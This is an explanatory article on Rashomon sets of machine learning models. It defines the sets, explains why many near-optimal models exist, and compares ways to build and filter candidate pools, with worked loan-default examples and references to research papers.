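# Rashomon sets of machine learning models: how accurate models are selected and grouped by their predictions for a sample

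## What a Rashomon set of models is

In machine learning, a Rashomon set is the collection of models that perform almost as well as the best one on the same task. A developer usually trains many models, keeps the one with the best score and discards the rest, though many of those may have scored nearly as well. Models in the set may weight the input features differently and make opposite predictions for some cases. Researchers study the whole set to find out which results depend on which model the developer happened to keep.

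### Basic terms

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a category. Suppose a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will default on a loan. Each applicant's record is one sample. The items in the record, such as unpaid balances or recent credit inquiries, are its features, and the correct answer ("will default" or "will repay") is its label. The bank trains a classifier on past records whose labels it knows, adjusting the model's internal numbers until the predictions fit those labels.

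A model can memorise its training records, so fitting them well proves little. The bank therefore keeps some labelled records, called held-out data, out of training and uses them only to measure performance. Loss measures how badly a model does on a set of records, so lower is better. The simplest loss for a classifier is its error rate, which is 0.10 at 90% accuracy.

A model family, also called a "model class" or "hypothesis class" in some papers, is a group of models with the same structure. Linear models add up weighted features, decision trees apply a sequence of yes-or-no tests, and neural networks pass the features through layers of simple units with adjustable weights. The pool is every model the bank trains for the task, including any it later discards.

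A feature attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to a model's prediction for one sample. Two classifiers might both reject the same applicant, one mostly because of unpaid balances and the other mostly because of recent inquiries.

### Breiman's observation

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) used the name "Rashomon Effect" for the fact that a class of functions often contains "a multitude of different descriptions" of the data with about the same minimum error. For example, an analyst who wants to use the best five of 30 variables in a linear regression has about 140,000 combinations to choose from. Analysts usually keep the equation with the smallest residual sum of squares (the total of the squared gaps between predicted and actual values), but many other equations generally come within 1.0% of it. Breiman illustrated this with three equations of five variables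 each. Only one variable appears in two of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. An analyst would draw different conclusions about which variables matter depending on which equation they used.

The effect also occurs with decision trees and neural networks. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct minima (weight settings from which no small change lowers the loss) with about equal test errors.

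The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give incompatible accounts of how a samurai died, and viewers never learn which is true. In Breiman's analogy, the data are the agreed facts and each model is one witness's account.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that Breiman quoted a 1989 textbook in which McCullagh and Nelder warned that data often support several models almost equally. Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against statisticians who drew conclusions about nature from a single well-fitting model, and Rudin thinks that argument has held up. Breiman's other claim, that accurate models generally have to be complicated, has held up less well, because if a noisy dataset admits a great many good models, some of them are likely to be simple.

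Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained seven types of classifier on loan data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. The dataset has 23 features of credit history and a label for default. Average test accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, but the classifiers used the features very differently. Scrambling an external risk score raised the loss of the boosted trees (many small trees added together) by 18% and that of logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) by only 2%. Logistic regression depended far more on the share of available credit already in use. Scrambling that feature raised its loss by 23% but made no difference for the most accurate classifier, an additive risk model that combines several sub-scores.

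Those percentages describe reliance across a whole dataset. Two models with the same percentages could still have different feature attributions, which each describe a single prediction, such as one applicant's rejection.

### The formal definition

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the observation into a definition. In its common form it reads:

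R(ε) = {f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

- F is the model family under study. It can also be several families taken together.
- f is any one model in F.
- L(f) is the loss of that model.
- f* is the model with the lowest loss in F, or a reference model that the researcher has chosen.
- ε (epsilon) is the tolerance: how much worse than f* a model may be and still count as accurate.
- R(ε) is the Rashomon set at that tolerance.

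The set contains every model in the family whose loss is at most ε higher than that of f*. For example, we can treat the average accuracy of each of the seven FICO classifiers from Rudin and colleagues as the accuracy of a single model, and use the additive risk model as f*. Its loss is 0.262, so a tolerance of ε = 0.02 admits any classifier with a loss up to 0.282.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Loss | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 |
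|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive risk model | 73.8% | 0.262 | in | in | in |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.269 | in | in | in |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 72.7% | 0.273 | out | in | in |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.277 | out | in | in |
| Neural network | 72.2% | 0.278 | out | in | in |
| Support vector machine (straight boundary) | 72.0% | 0.280 | out | in | in |
| Random forest (a vote among many trees) | 69.7% | 0.303 | out | out | in |

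The set has two members at the strictest of these tolerances, then six and then seven as the tolerance loosens. It never shrinks as ε grows, because any model that satisfies L(f) ≤ L(f*) + 0.01 also satisfies L(f) ≤ L(f*) + 0.02. The choice of tolerance therefore determines much of what a study finds. It must also account for measurement precision, since the accuracies above have margins of roughly two to three percentage points over ten test splits, which is more than the gaps between most of the classifiers.

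Papers use different reference models in the formula, and the choice affects which models the set includes. Fisher and colleagues compare every model with a reference fixed in advance, such as a flowchart that a hospital already uses to predict the severity of injuries. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) instead uses the model with the lowest training loss. At the same ε, a reference with a higher loss lets more models into the set.

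The set also depends on the data used to compute L. Ideally, L would be the expected loss over the whole population, which for the bank means everyone who might apply, but that distribution is unknown. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025), a study of driving scenes, therefore uses the average loss on a validation set instead. Semenova and colleagues measure loss on the training data, which suits their theoretical questions about how models generalise. This would be risky for a bank, because a tree that had memorised the training records would have a perfect score and be included in the set.

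### The full set and the empirical set

Finding every model in a Rashomon set is much harder than defining the set, but researchers can do it for a few model families. Rudin and colleagues describe *TreeFARMS*, an algorithm that finds all the good sparse decision trees (trees with few branches) for a dataset. They show a set of 1,365 such trees for COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal records used to predict reoffending. Similar algorithms exist for simple scoring systems and sparse additive models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) adds the case of linear models. If each linear model is a point whose coordinates are its coefficients, the good models fill an ellipsoid around the least-squares solution.

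Neural networks allow nothing of the kind. Their weights vary continuously, and Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, note that computing the exact set is generally intractable. They train a finite pool of K models instead and apply the same test inside it:

empirical Rashomon set = {f ∈ pool : L(f) ≤ L(best model in the pool) + ε}

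According to *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026), the usual way to build a Rashomon set is to train models from scratch with different random starting weights, reject those outside the tolerance, and repeat until enough have passed.

Unlike the full set, an empirical set contains only the models that the chosen training procedure happened to reach. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) observe in *CASHomon Sets* that even tuning can generally reach only some of the good models in a family. If all the models in an empirical set agree, their agreement may therefore reflect the training procedure more than the task.

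The pool test also measures tolerance from the best model in the pool, which may have a higher loss than the best possible model. Suppose the best possible network for the bank's task has a loss of 0.24, but the best one in the pool has a loss of 0.26. With a tolerance of 0.02, the pool test keeps models with losses up to 0.28, while the full set includes only those with losses up to 0.26. The pool test can therefore keep models that don't belong to the full set. Nobody can check how often this happens with large neural networks, because their true minimum loss is unknown.

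The term "empirical Rashomon set" also has an older meaning, which is easily confused with this one. Fisher and colleagues and Semenova and colleagues use "empirical" to mean that the loss comes from observed data, and their set can still include any model in the family, trained or not. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) follows that usage, with test error as the loss and a chosen reference model as the benchmark. Under the pool-based definition, the set is a finite list of trained models that a researcher can run on an applicant's record.

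### Why many good models exist

Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, divides the causes into statistical, structural and procedural ones. In practice, they differ mainly in whether more data would help.

Statistical sources come from having a limited number of noisy records. If the bank measures a classifier with a true error rate of 26% on 500 held-out loans, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about two percentage points. With 50,000 loans, it moves the rate by about a fifth of a point, and differences between models that looked equally accurate start to become detectable. Outcomes are also noisy. Some borrowers default because they fall ill, and nothing in a credit record predicts that. Parikh describes a chain of effects from work by Semenova and others. Noise makes the loss vary more from one draw of data to the next, and complex models then overfit.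 Developers respond by moving to simpler families, where a larger share of the models perform about equally well.

More data reduces this kind of multiplicity by exposing models that looked good only by luck. Parikh writes that it vanishes in the limit of infinite data when the family contains the true process. But when ε is above zero, any model whose true loss is within ε of the best stays in the set, however many loans the bank collects.

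Some sources of multiplicity are structural, meaning they come from the learning problem itself. One is the shape of the loss. For some simple models the loss has a single lowest point, but for a neural network it has many low points of similar depth, and adding more records of the same kind does not merge them. Some of this multiplicity is trivial. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, does not change the network's output for any applicant, so a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 arrangements that all compute the same function.

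Missing information is the other structural source. If the bank never recorded job security, it cannot tell from its data whether low balances lead people to repay or merely accompany steady work. Another million records with the same columns would not answer that question. The bank would need a new measurement, an experiment or an extra assumption.

Procedural sources of multiplicity are the choices and shortcuts made in building a model: the random starting weights, the order of the training records, when training stops, and the limits a developer places on the model family. If the true pattern is complicated and the bank insists on very short decision trees, many different short trees may approximate it about equally badly. Better optimisation or a broader family could in principle reduce this multiplicity, but collecting more data does not address it directly.

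*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, also counts decisions about how to process the data and evaluate the models among the developer's choices. It distinguishes choices made for a known effect from those made by convention or arbitrarily. The standard example of an arbitrary choice is the random seed, the number that fixes the random steps of a training run.

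In practice the sources are hard to separate, as Parikh acknowledges. In Breiman's 100 neural-network runs, for example, the new starting weights were a procedural change, but the 32 minima they led to were features of the loss landscape. A bank that finds 40 good models in its pool cannot tell from that number how many would still be good on a larger dataset.

### Similar performance and agreement on a sample

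The definition of a Rashomon set only sets a condition on loss, which is an average over many samples, so two models in the set can predict different labels for the same sample. For example, if one model misjudges only applicants 1 to 10 out of 100 and another misjudges only applicants 11 to 20, both are 90% accurate, but they give opposite answers for 20 people.

Models belong to an empirical Rashomon set because they perform similarly, and for a given sample they can be divided into agreement groups, each containing the models that predict the same label. The two models are in different agreement groups for applicant 5 but in the same group for applicant 50. The groups have to be worked out separately for each applicant, unless a researcher compares whole prediction patterns, which are the lists of labels that models give across a dataset. Models in the same group can all be wrong. A third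 model that also misjudges applicant 5 would be in the first model's group, and that group may well be larger than the one with the correct label.

Ganesh and colleagues build this separation into a general definition, which uses a list of performance measures and a threshold for each. Two models belong to the same Rashomon set if they differ by no more than the threshold on every measure. The measures might be accuracy alone, or accuracy together with the error rate for a particular group of borrowers. Two models in the same set show multiplicity if they differ by more than a set amount on another measure, such as their predictions or explanations. When that measure is the predicted label, the models show predictive multiplicity, which means they are similarly accurate but give conflicting predictions for some samples.

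The general version is flexible, but unlike the formula with f*, it compares models with each other rather than with a benchmark. Taken literally, it would put two equally useless classifiers in one Rashomon set. It can also fail to define a single set. With a threshold of two percentage points, a model at 72% accuracy matches models at 70% and 74%, but those two do not match each other. Heilmann and colleagues adopt the definition but explain it as the models within ε of the optimal value, which restores the benchmark.

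Some researchers require models to agree in their predictions as well as perform similarly. Spieker and colleagues describe an experiment by Müller and colleagues (2023), who trained models from different starting points to give exactly the same outputs on a dataset and still found that their explanations disagreed. Apicella and colleagues don't change the Rashomon set itself. They apply the agreement condition later, comparing feature attributions only between pairs of models that predict the same class for the same input. This separates three things that "Rashomon effect" is loosely used to cover: how many good models there are, how often their predictions conflict, and whether they use the same features when their predictions match. Apicella and colleagues caution that different attributions are evidence of different reasons but do not prove that the models compute their answers by different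 mechanisms.

### The procedure in order

For the bank, the whole procedure has four steps:

1. Train a pool of classifiers on the same task, varying the starting weights, the model family or other choices.
2. Filter the pool by measuring each classifier's loss on held-out data and discarding those outside the tolerance. The survivors form the empirical Rashomon set.
3. Group the survivors by the label they predict for a particular applicant.
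4. Compare the models, both between groups and within them. Between groups the question is how the accurate models split over this applicant. Within a group it is whether models with the same answer have similar feature attributions.

Steps 1 and 2 can give very different results for different model families. Spieker and colleagues trained 100 boosted-tree models and 116 graph neural networks (which take objects and their relations as input) to predict what a vehicle would do in a traffic scene. They kept every model that reached at least 95% of the best performance in its family, which included all 100 tree models but only 32 of the neural networks. To compare explanations, they computed the neural networks' attributions for the action the vehicle actually took, even when a network had predicted a different action. This skips step 3, so the comparison can mix networks that gave the same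 answer for different reasons with networks that gave different answers.

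## Training the pool of candidate models

The later steps can only filter and compare models already in the pool, so a good model left out of it has no effect on the results. For neural networks, researchers either train from scratch many times or alter a network they have already trained. For a few simpler model families, they can list the good models directly.

### Retraining one architecture

The simplest method is to fix the architecture (the number, type and size of a network's layers), the data and the settings, and train the network repeatedly with a new random seed each time. Producing a hundred networks requires a hundred full training runs. Breiman trained his 100 small networks this way, and researchers still use the method as the baseline for newer ones.

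A seed can control several random steps. Apicella and colleagues separate three of them: the starting weights, the order of the training records, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Each of their pools contains 100 networks that differ in either one of these steps or all three. They trained 80 pools, or 8,000 networks, to cover five datasets, four batch sizes (how many records the network processes before each update of its weights) and four ways of varying the seeds. This was practical because the networks are small. If the bank's network took a day to train, a pool of 100 would take one machine more than three months.

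Retraining cannot produce models with other architectures, and it rarely finds some weight settings that would be just as accurate. It also doesn't search for models that disagree with each other. Hsu and Calmon (2022) note in *Rashomon Capacity* that randomly drawn models may not differ much in their scores, so a researcher may need a very large pool to find ones that do. They cite an earlier study that collected 250,000 decision trees.

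### Training several model families

The bank can widen the pool by training boosted trees, logistic regressions and neural networks, each with many hyperparameter settings. Hyperparameters are choices a developer makes before training, such as the maximum depth of a tree. A grid lists a few values for each hyperparameter, and the developer trains one model for every combination. A grid with four depths, five learning rates (how much each new tree changes the prediction) and five numbers of trees produces 100 boosted tree models. Another 20 logistic regressions and 30 neural networks would bring the pool to 150.

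Automated machine learning (AutoML) systems run this kind of search. Apicella and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cavus and colleagues that takes near-optimal models from an AutoML system and combines their feature-effect curves, which plot how a model's prediction changes with one feature.

Training the pool takes enough compute for every run, including those for settings that turn out badly. A grid misses good models that lie between its points or belong to families the developer left out. If each setting is trained with only one seed, the developer can't tell whether two models differ because of their settings or because of chance. Training each setting with several seeds would separate the two, but would take several times as much compute.

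The choice of grid also affects how large the Rashomon set looks. Cavus and colleagues use the share of candidates that pass the performance test as a rough indicator of how much explanations might vary. If 60 of the bank's 150 models pass, the share is 40%. If the bank then adds 100 trees that are too shallow to be accurate, the share drops to 24%, although the same 60 models pass. An AutoML system can raise the share, because it usually spends more of its runs near settings that have already scored well.

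### Drawing dropout variants of one network

Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, create candidate models from a single trained network without retraining it. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends, but Hsu and colleagues apply it to the finished network, record which parts it removed, and treat what remains as a new model. Each repetition with a new random selection gives another model. In a second version, called Gaussian dropout, they multiply the weights by random numbers close to 1 instead of removing any.

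The dropout rate p is the probability of removing each weight, and it controls how much accuracy a variant loses. For ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights, the authors prove a guarantee. If the features are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, then:

P(variant is in the Rashomon set) ≥ 1 − (1 + λ)pM / ε

Here M is an upper limit on the sum of the squared weights. Removing a weight w adds (1 + λ)w² to the loss, and dropout removes each weight with probability p, so the average increase is at most (1 + λ)pM. If this average is small compared with ε, few variants can have an increase above ε. With λ = 0.1, M = 1 and ε = 0.1, at least 89% of variants are in the set at a dropout rate of 1%. At a rate of 5%, the guaranteed share falls to 45%.

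The guarantee is much weaker for neural networks because the bound on the extra loss grows exponentially with the number of layers. In practice, researchers have to measure the loss of each variant.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on six financial and medical datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and drawing 100 variants at each dropout setting. The variants' accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original network's. Producing a variant with Gaussian dropout was 29 to 306 times faster than retraining, not counting the time to train the original. At the same loss limit, the variants usually disagreed more than retrained networks did. On a bank-marketing dataset and a mammography dataset, dropout found many conflicting predictions where retraining found almost none.

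That advantage may not carry over to large networks, where the variants can stay so close to the original that they vary less than retrained networks would. A suggested remedy is to retrain a few networks first and then draw variants from each. The method also requires access to the weights, which a bank that rents its model from an outside provider may not have.

Researchers still use dropout when they need very large pools. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, drew 5,000 variants of a single trained network at each of ten dropout rates between 1% and 10%, which gave them 50,000 models per dataset. They call each batch of 5,000 a Rashomon set, but dropout only makes it likely that a variant is accurate enough, so these pools need the same performance test as any other.

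### Perturbing the weights toward a chosen prediction

Hsu and Calmon change the weights deliberately instead of at random. For a given sample x and class k, they look for the accurate model that gives that class the highest score:

maximise the score of class k for x, subject to L(f) ≤ the loss limit

For applicant 5, the bank would start from a trained network and adjust all its weights slightly in the direction that most increases the score for "will default". It would repeat this until another step would take the loss over the limit. It would then return to the original network and do the same for "will repay". If the two networks predict different labels, the bank knows that similarly accurate networks disagree about this applicant.

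The method produces one model per class for each sample. Hsu and Calmon prove that this many models can be enough. However large the Rashomon set is, some group of models no larger than the number of classes captures the full spread of scores for a sample, as measured by their Rashomon capacity. The search may not find that group, because it moves in small steps from one starting network and can miss better candidates elsewhere. But on the four datasets Hsu and Calmon tested, it found a wider spread of scores than 100 retrained networks did.

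They describe perturbation as less computationally intensive than retraining, whereas Hsu and colleagues, in a later study, call it the most computationally intensive of the methods they compared. Hsu and colleagues report times for four datasets, shown here as multiples of the time needed to draw one variant with Gaussian dropout.

| Dataset | Retraining, per model | Weight perturbation, per model |
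|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 268 | 5,345 |
| Dermatology | 29 | 1,122 |
| Mammography | 130 | 4,238 |
| Contraception | 78 | 2,953 |

Each perturbed model took about 20 to 39 times as long as a retrained one. Which method is faster overall depends on how many applicants the bank checks. At those rates, the two searches for applicant 5 would take as long as retraining 40 to 78 networks, which is less time than training a pool of 100. Checking 500 applicants would require 1,000 searches and take far longer than training the pool, which the bank could reuse for every applicant.

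Newer methods alter a smaller part of the network. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists two: rescaling and shifting the signals that pass between layers, and perturbing only the final layer. Changing only the final layer leaves fewer weights to search over, but every variant computes the same internal features from the applicant's record.

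### Listing every good model in a restricted family

Enumeration returns every good model in a family, so it leaves no gaps within that family. TreeFARMS, which Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, was the first algorithm to do this for sparse decision trees on real datasets. It takes a training set with yes-or-no features and scores each tree by an objective that penalises size as well as errors:

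objective = share of training records misclassified + λ × number of leaves

A leaf is an endpoint of the tree, where the tree assigns a label. The tolerance here is relative, so a tree qualifies if its objective is at most (1 + ε) times that of the best tree.

The algorithm first finds the best tree, whose objective sets the threshold. Suppose the bank has 1,000 training records, the penalty λ is 0.01 per leaf and the best tree has an objective of 0.270. With ε = 0.1, the threshold is 1.1 × 0.270 = 0.297. The algorithm then builds trees from the top down. A partial tree has some leaves that are final and others that the algorithm may still split. If a partial tree has three leaves and the only final one misclassifies 200 records, the other two will at best make no errors, so no tree that grows from it can have an objective below 0.200 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.230. This bound is under the threshold,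 so the algorithm continues to search the trees that grow from this one.

A tighter bound uses records that have identical features but different labels. No tree can separate such records, so every tree makes at least as many errors in each group as there are records with the less common label. If the two unfinished leaves contain 80 of these unavoidable errors, the lower bound rises to 0.310. The algorithm then discards the partial tree and every tree that could grow from it. This never removes a good tree, because the bound assumes the best possible outcome.

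TreeFARMS stores the surviving trees compactly by grouping subtrees that cover the same records and have exactly the same objective. Many subtrees meet this condition because errors are counted in whole numbers. The algorithm then records which left-hand and right-hand groups can be combined under a split. If a left-hand group has 40 subtrees and a right-hand group has 50, one stored pair of groups represents 2,000 trees.

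The sets can be enormous. Xin and colleagues found about 10⁸ good trees for Monk2, a small benchmark dataset. For COMPAS, they found 10¹² with a penalty of 0.005 and a tolerance of 15%, while Rudin and colleagues show a set of 1,365 for the same data. A set of 10¹² is too large to hold in memory as a list, but researchers can use the compact form to draw trees from it at random, each with the same probability.

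TreeFARMS needs the tolerance in advance and returns trees in no particular order, so a search that stops early may miss the best ones. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduces an algorithm that returns trees from best to worst. It keeps a sorted list of subtrees for each side of a split. If the left subtrees have objectives of 0.10 and 0.40 and the right subtrees have 0.10 and 0.32, the best combination is 0.20. The next candidates are 0.42 and 0.50, so the algorithm returns 0.42 next and saves 0.50 for later. A researcher can therefore ask for the best 10,000 trees without guessing which tolerance would yield that many. The algorithm also computes the same full set up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS.

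A short list of the best trees can sometimes replace a longer one. Arslan and colleagues compared the five most important features in the top 100 trees with those in the top 10,000. The overlap was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 26 of 29 datasets. The full feature rankings matched less well, meeting the study's threshold for close agreement on only 17 datasets.

Two algorithms from 2026 are faster still. PRAXIS, which Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) present in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, does not guarantee finding every good tree. For each possible split, it quickly builds a reasonably good tree on both sides and drops the split if the result is over the threshold. It can therefore drop a split that a better completion would have saved, whereas TreeFARMS avoids this by calculating how good a completed tree could be. In tests against exact methods, PRAXIS recovered at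 least 98% of the good trees on average for every dataset. On a dataset of customer records with 472 yes-or-no features, it took 35 seconds, while the ordered algorithm took more than 34 hours. It also processed a physics dataset of 11 million records in about 40 minutes, while no other method finished within 90 hours and 200 GB of memory.

All of these algorithms require yes-or-no features, so the bank would first have to turn an account balance into questions such as "is it above $5,000?". Researchers often allow only a few cut-off points per feature to keep the search manageable, but *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hide good trees, important features and conflicting predictions. Its algorithm considers every cut-off in the data but safely skips many of them. Suppose the best trees that split at $5,000 have an objective of 85, counted in errors, and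 the limit is 75. Moving the cut-off so that eight applicants change sides can lower the objective by at most eight, to 77, which is still above the limit, so the algorithm can rule out the new cut-off without testing it. On a bike-rental dataset, the exact version was 63 times faster than the ordered algorithm, the only other exact method to finish. With the stronger of the quick tree-building methods, faster approximate versions recovered an average of at least 94.5% of the trees in their worst case.

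Additive models give each feature its own curve and sum the results. Their weights vary continuously, so there are infinitely many good models and they cannot all be listed. Hsu and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues (2023) that instead approximates the set of good sparse additive models with high-dimensional ellipsoids. Researchers can then draw as many models as they need from inside the ellipsoids, which takes far less computation than retraining, though models near the edge may fall slightly outside the tolerance.

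The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes "enumeration-free" methods, which compute extreme properties of a Rashomon set without listing its models. For linear classifiers, for example, an optimiser can find the largest number of predictions that would change if the bank switched to another good model.

Enumeration is complete only for the family and objective that the researcher chose. A list of every good tree of depth five contains no deeper trees or neural networks. The tree algorithms measure errors on the training data, so a bank would still have to test the listed trees on held-out records.

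### Why a pool is not a uniform draw

The share of models in a pool that predict default for an applicant is a reliable estimate of the share among all accurate models only if every accurate model had the same chance of entering the pool. Suppose the full set contains 1,000 accurate trees, of which 600 predict that applicant 5 will default and 400 predict repayment. A uniform random draw of 100 would include about 60 that predict default. A training method that always splits on unpaid balances first might produce only trees from a part of the set where 90% predict default, so a pool of 100 would include about 90 that predict default, even though every tree in it is accurate.

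Xin and colleagues had the full Rashomon set, so they could check how much of it ordinary training misses. They trained trees on many resampled versions of the data with three standard algorithms, and drew more from BART, a Bayesian method that samples trees in proportion to how plausible they are given the data. On Monk2, BART found 488 distinct trees in the 46 seconds that TreeFARMS took to find 10⁸. The other methods found around 20,000 each. Most of the trees from these methods were not good enough to belong to the set, and even if all 20,000 had been, they would have made up 0.02% of it.

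Each method of building a pool distorts the vote differently. In a mixed pool, the model family with the largest grid has the most votes. Dropout variants cluster around one network and tend to repeat its predictions. Weight perturbation pushes one model toward each label, so an even split between two labels may reflect only the design of the search. For retraining, Apicella and colleagues found that the choice of which random steps vary affects both how many networks pass the performance test and how often they disagree.

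For neural networks, it is unclear what a uniform draw would mean, because many weight settings compute the same function. Drawing evenly over weights therefore gives different results from drawing evenly over functions. Trees are easier because a researcher can count each one once, but two trees with different structures can still give the same label to every record. A prediction pattern that many trees produce then gets more votes than one that few trees produce, even though the number of trees isn't evidence of which pattern is correct.

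Pools are better suited to showing that disagreement exists than to ruling it out. A single pair of accurate models that disagree about applicant 5 shows that the decision depends on which model the bank keeps, but if no pair disagrees, a conflicting model may still exist outside the pool. Hsu and Calmon therefore treat measures of disagreement from a partial set as underestimates. This holds only if every model in the partial set belongs to the full set, which a cutoff based on the best model in the pool can't guarantee.

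### How many models to train

A larger pool gives a more stable estimate of the Rashomon fraction, the share of the pool that falls within the tolerance. Apicella and colleagues measured this stability with a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws models at random from a pool to see how much the estimate varies. They ran 500 redraws for each of their 80 pools and used ten tolerances. The table gives the results in percentage points.

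| Models drawn | Median standard deviation | 75th percentile of standard deviation | Median distance from full-pool estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 17.0 | 14.3 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 8.2 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| 75 | 3.8 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 1.2 |

With 10 models, the estimated fraction typically varies by about 10 percentage points from one draw to the next. With 100 models, it typically varies by about three points, but by 6.6 or more for a quarter of the cases. The typical variation therefore falls by a factor of about three, close to the square root of ten expected from random sampling. If the pattern continued, halving the variation would take about 400 models.

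Small pools probably also give estimates that are too high. The best of 10 models is usually worse than the best of 100, so the cutoff is looser and a larger share of the pool passes. This would help explain why estimates from 10 models are typically 14.3 points from the full-pool estimate, which is more than their standard deviation. The last column measures distance from the estimate for the original 100 models, so it can't show how far that estimate is from a 1,000-model estimate.

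The pool can also miss predictions worth knowing about, even when the fraction is stable. Suppose one in every 100 good networks that retraining can produce would approve applicant 5. A set of 10 good networks has about a 10% chance of including one that approves, and a set of 100 has a 63% chance. The bank would need about 300 to raise the chance to 95%.

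## Removing the models that perform too poorly

The bank now has a pool of trained classifiers and a measured loss for each. It still has to decide how much worse than the best a classifier can be before discarding it. Researchers use several rules for this, so two studies that both report a tolerance of 5% may have used very different cutoffs.

### Six rules applied to one pool

The table shows an example pool of six classifiers, A to F, tested on the same applicants. It lists each classifier's accuracy and the share of actual defaulters it identified.

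| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 79.2% | 78.0% | 76.4% | 75.5% | 73.5% |
| Defaulters identified | 55% | 62% | 56% | 63% | 60% | 64% |

Each of the following rules keeps a different set of classifiers:

| Rule | Requirement | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of the best accuracy | accuracy of at least 75.0% | A, B, C, D, E |
| At least 95% of the best accuracy | accuracy of at least 76.0% | A, B, C, D |
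| At most 105% of the lowest error rate | error rate of at most 21.0% | A, B |
| Within 5 points of a reference model, C | accuracy of at least 73.0% | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| Top three | one of the three highest accuracies | A, B, C |
| Within 5 points of the best on both metrics | accuracy of at least 75.0%, at least 59% of defaulters identified | B, D, E |

The first rule is an absolute margin, as in the formal definition. The next two are relative margins, one on accuracy and one on error. If the best model is 80% accurate, a 5% margin is four percentage points on accuracy but one point on error. The difference between the two margins grows as models improve. If the best classifier were 99% accurate, a 5% margin on accuracy would admit classifiers with up to almost six times its error rate, while a 5% margin on error would require an accuracy of at least 98.95%.

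Papers don't always make clear whether the margin is a fixed amount or a percentage of the best performance. In their driving-scene study, Spieker and colleagues define the set by adding ε to the loss of a reference model, but in practice they keep models with at least 95% of the best performance. Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, filters credit models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random non-defaulter. The formula multiplies the best AUC by 0.95, but a figure caption describes the margin as 0.05 of AUC. If the best AUC were 0.80, the cutoff would be 0.76 under the formula and 0.75 under the caption.

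Comparing against a reference model suits a bank that already uses C and wants to know which alternatives would be at most five points worse. Because C isn't the best classifier, this rule also keeps F.

The top-M rule keeps a fixed number of models, however well they perform. Haghighat and colleagues, for example, keep the top 25 by Brier score, a metric explained below. If 40 models are nearly tied for best, this rule drops 15 that are about as good as the ones it keeps. If only two models are good, it keeps 23 poor ones. Readers can work out the tolerance if the study reports the loss of the worst model kept. Here, keeping the top three models corresponds to a tolerance of two points.

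Using several metrics at once follows the general definition by Ganesh and colleagues. In the example, this removes A, the most accurate classifier, because A misses too many defaulters. Every metric needs a sensible benchmark. If the benchmark for identifying defaulters were a classifier that predicted default for everyone, it would identify 100% of them, which would raise the second cutoff to 95% and leave the set empty.

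None of these rules determines how large the tolerance should be. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) advises companies looking for a less discriminatory model to choose the highest possible error tolerance. In its analysis, the size of the set is an exponential whose base rises from 1 at zero tolerance to 2 at large tolerances, so a slightly looser cutoff can add many models. Most models in the set then have errors near the cutoff, so a company that picks one at random should be comfortable with one whose error is as high as the tolerance allows.

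The tolerance can also be chosen using the data. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) uses disagreement between models to decide which samples people should label next. In one experiment, average test accuracy across the set rose as the tolerance ε increased to 0.016, then fell. The paper suggests finding this value by training on part of the training data and measuring accuracy on the rest.

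### How a cutoff changes the mix of models

A filter can remove most of one model family and none of another. In the driving-scene study, models predicted a vehicle's direction and speed as one of 12 combinations, using data from 2,131 short scenes. The 5% tolerance kept all 100 boosted-tree models, which performed within 2% of each other, but only 32 of the 116 graph neural networks. Boosted trees therefore rose from 46% of the models trained to 76% of those kept.

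Spieker and colleagues filtered each family against its own best model because the trees classify pairs of objects, while the networks classify whole scenes. This guarantees that models from both families remain, but the remaining networks may be less accurate than the remaining trees.

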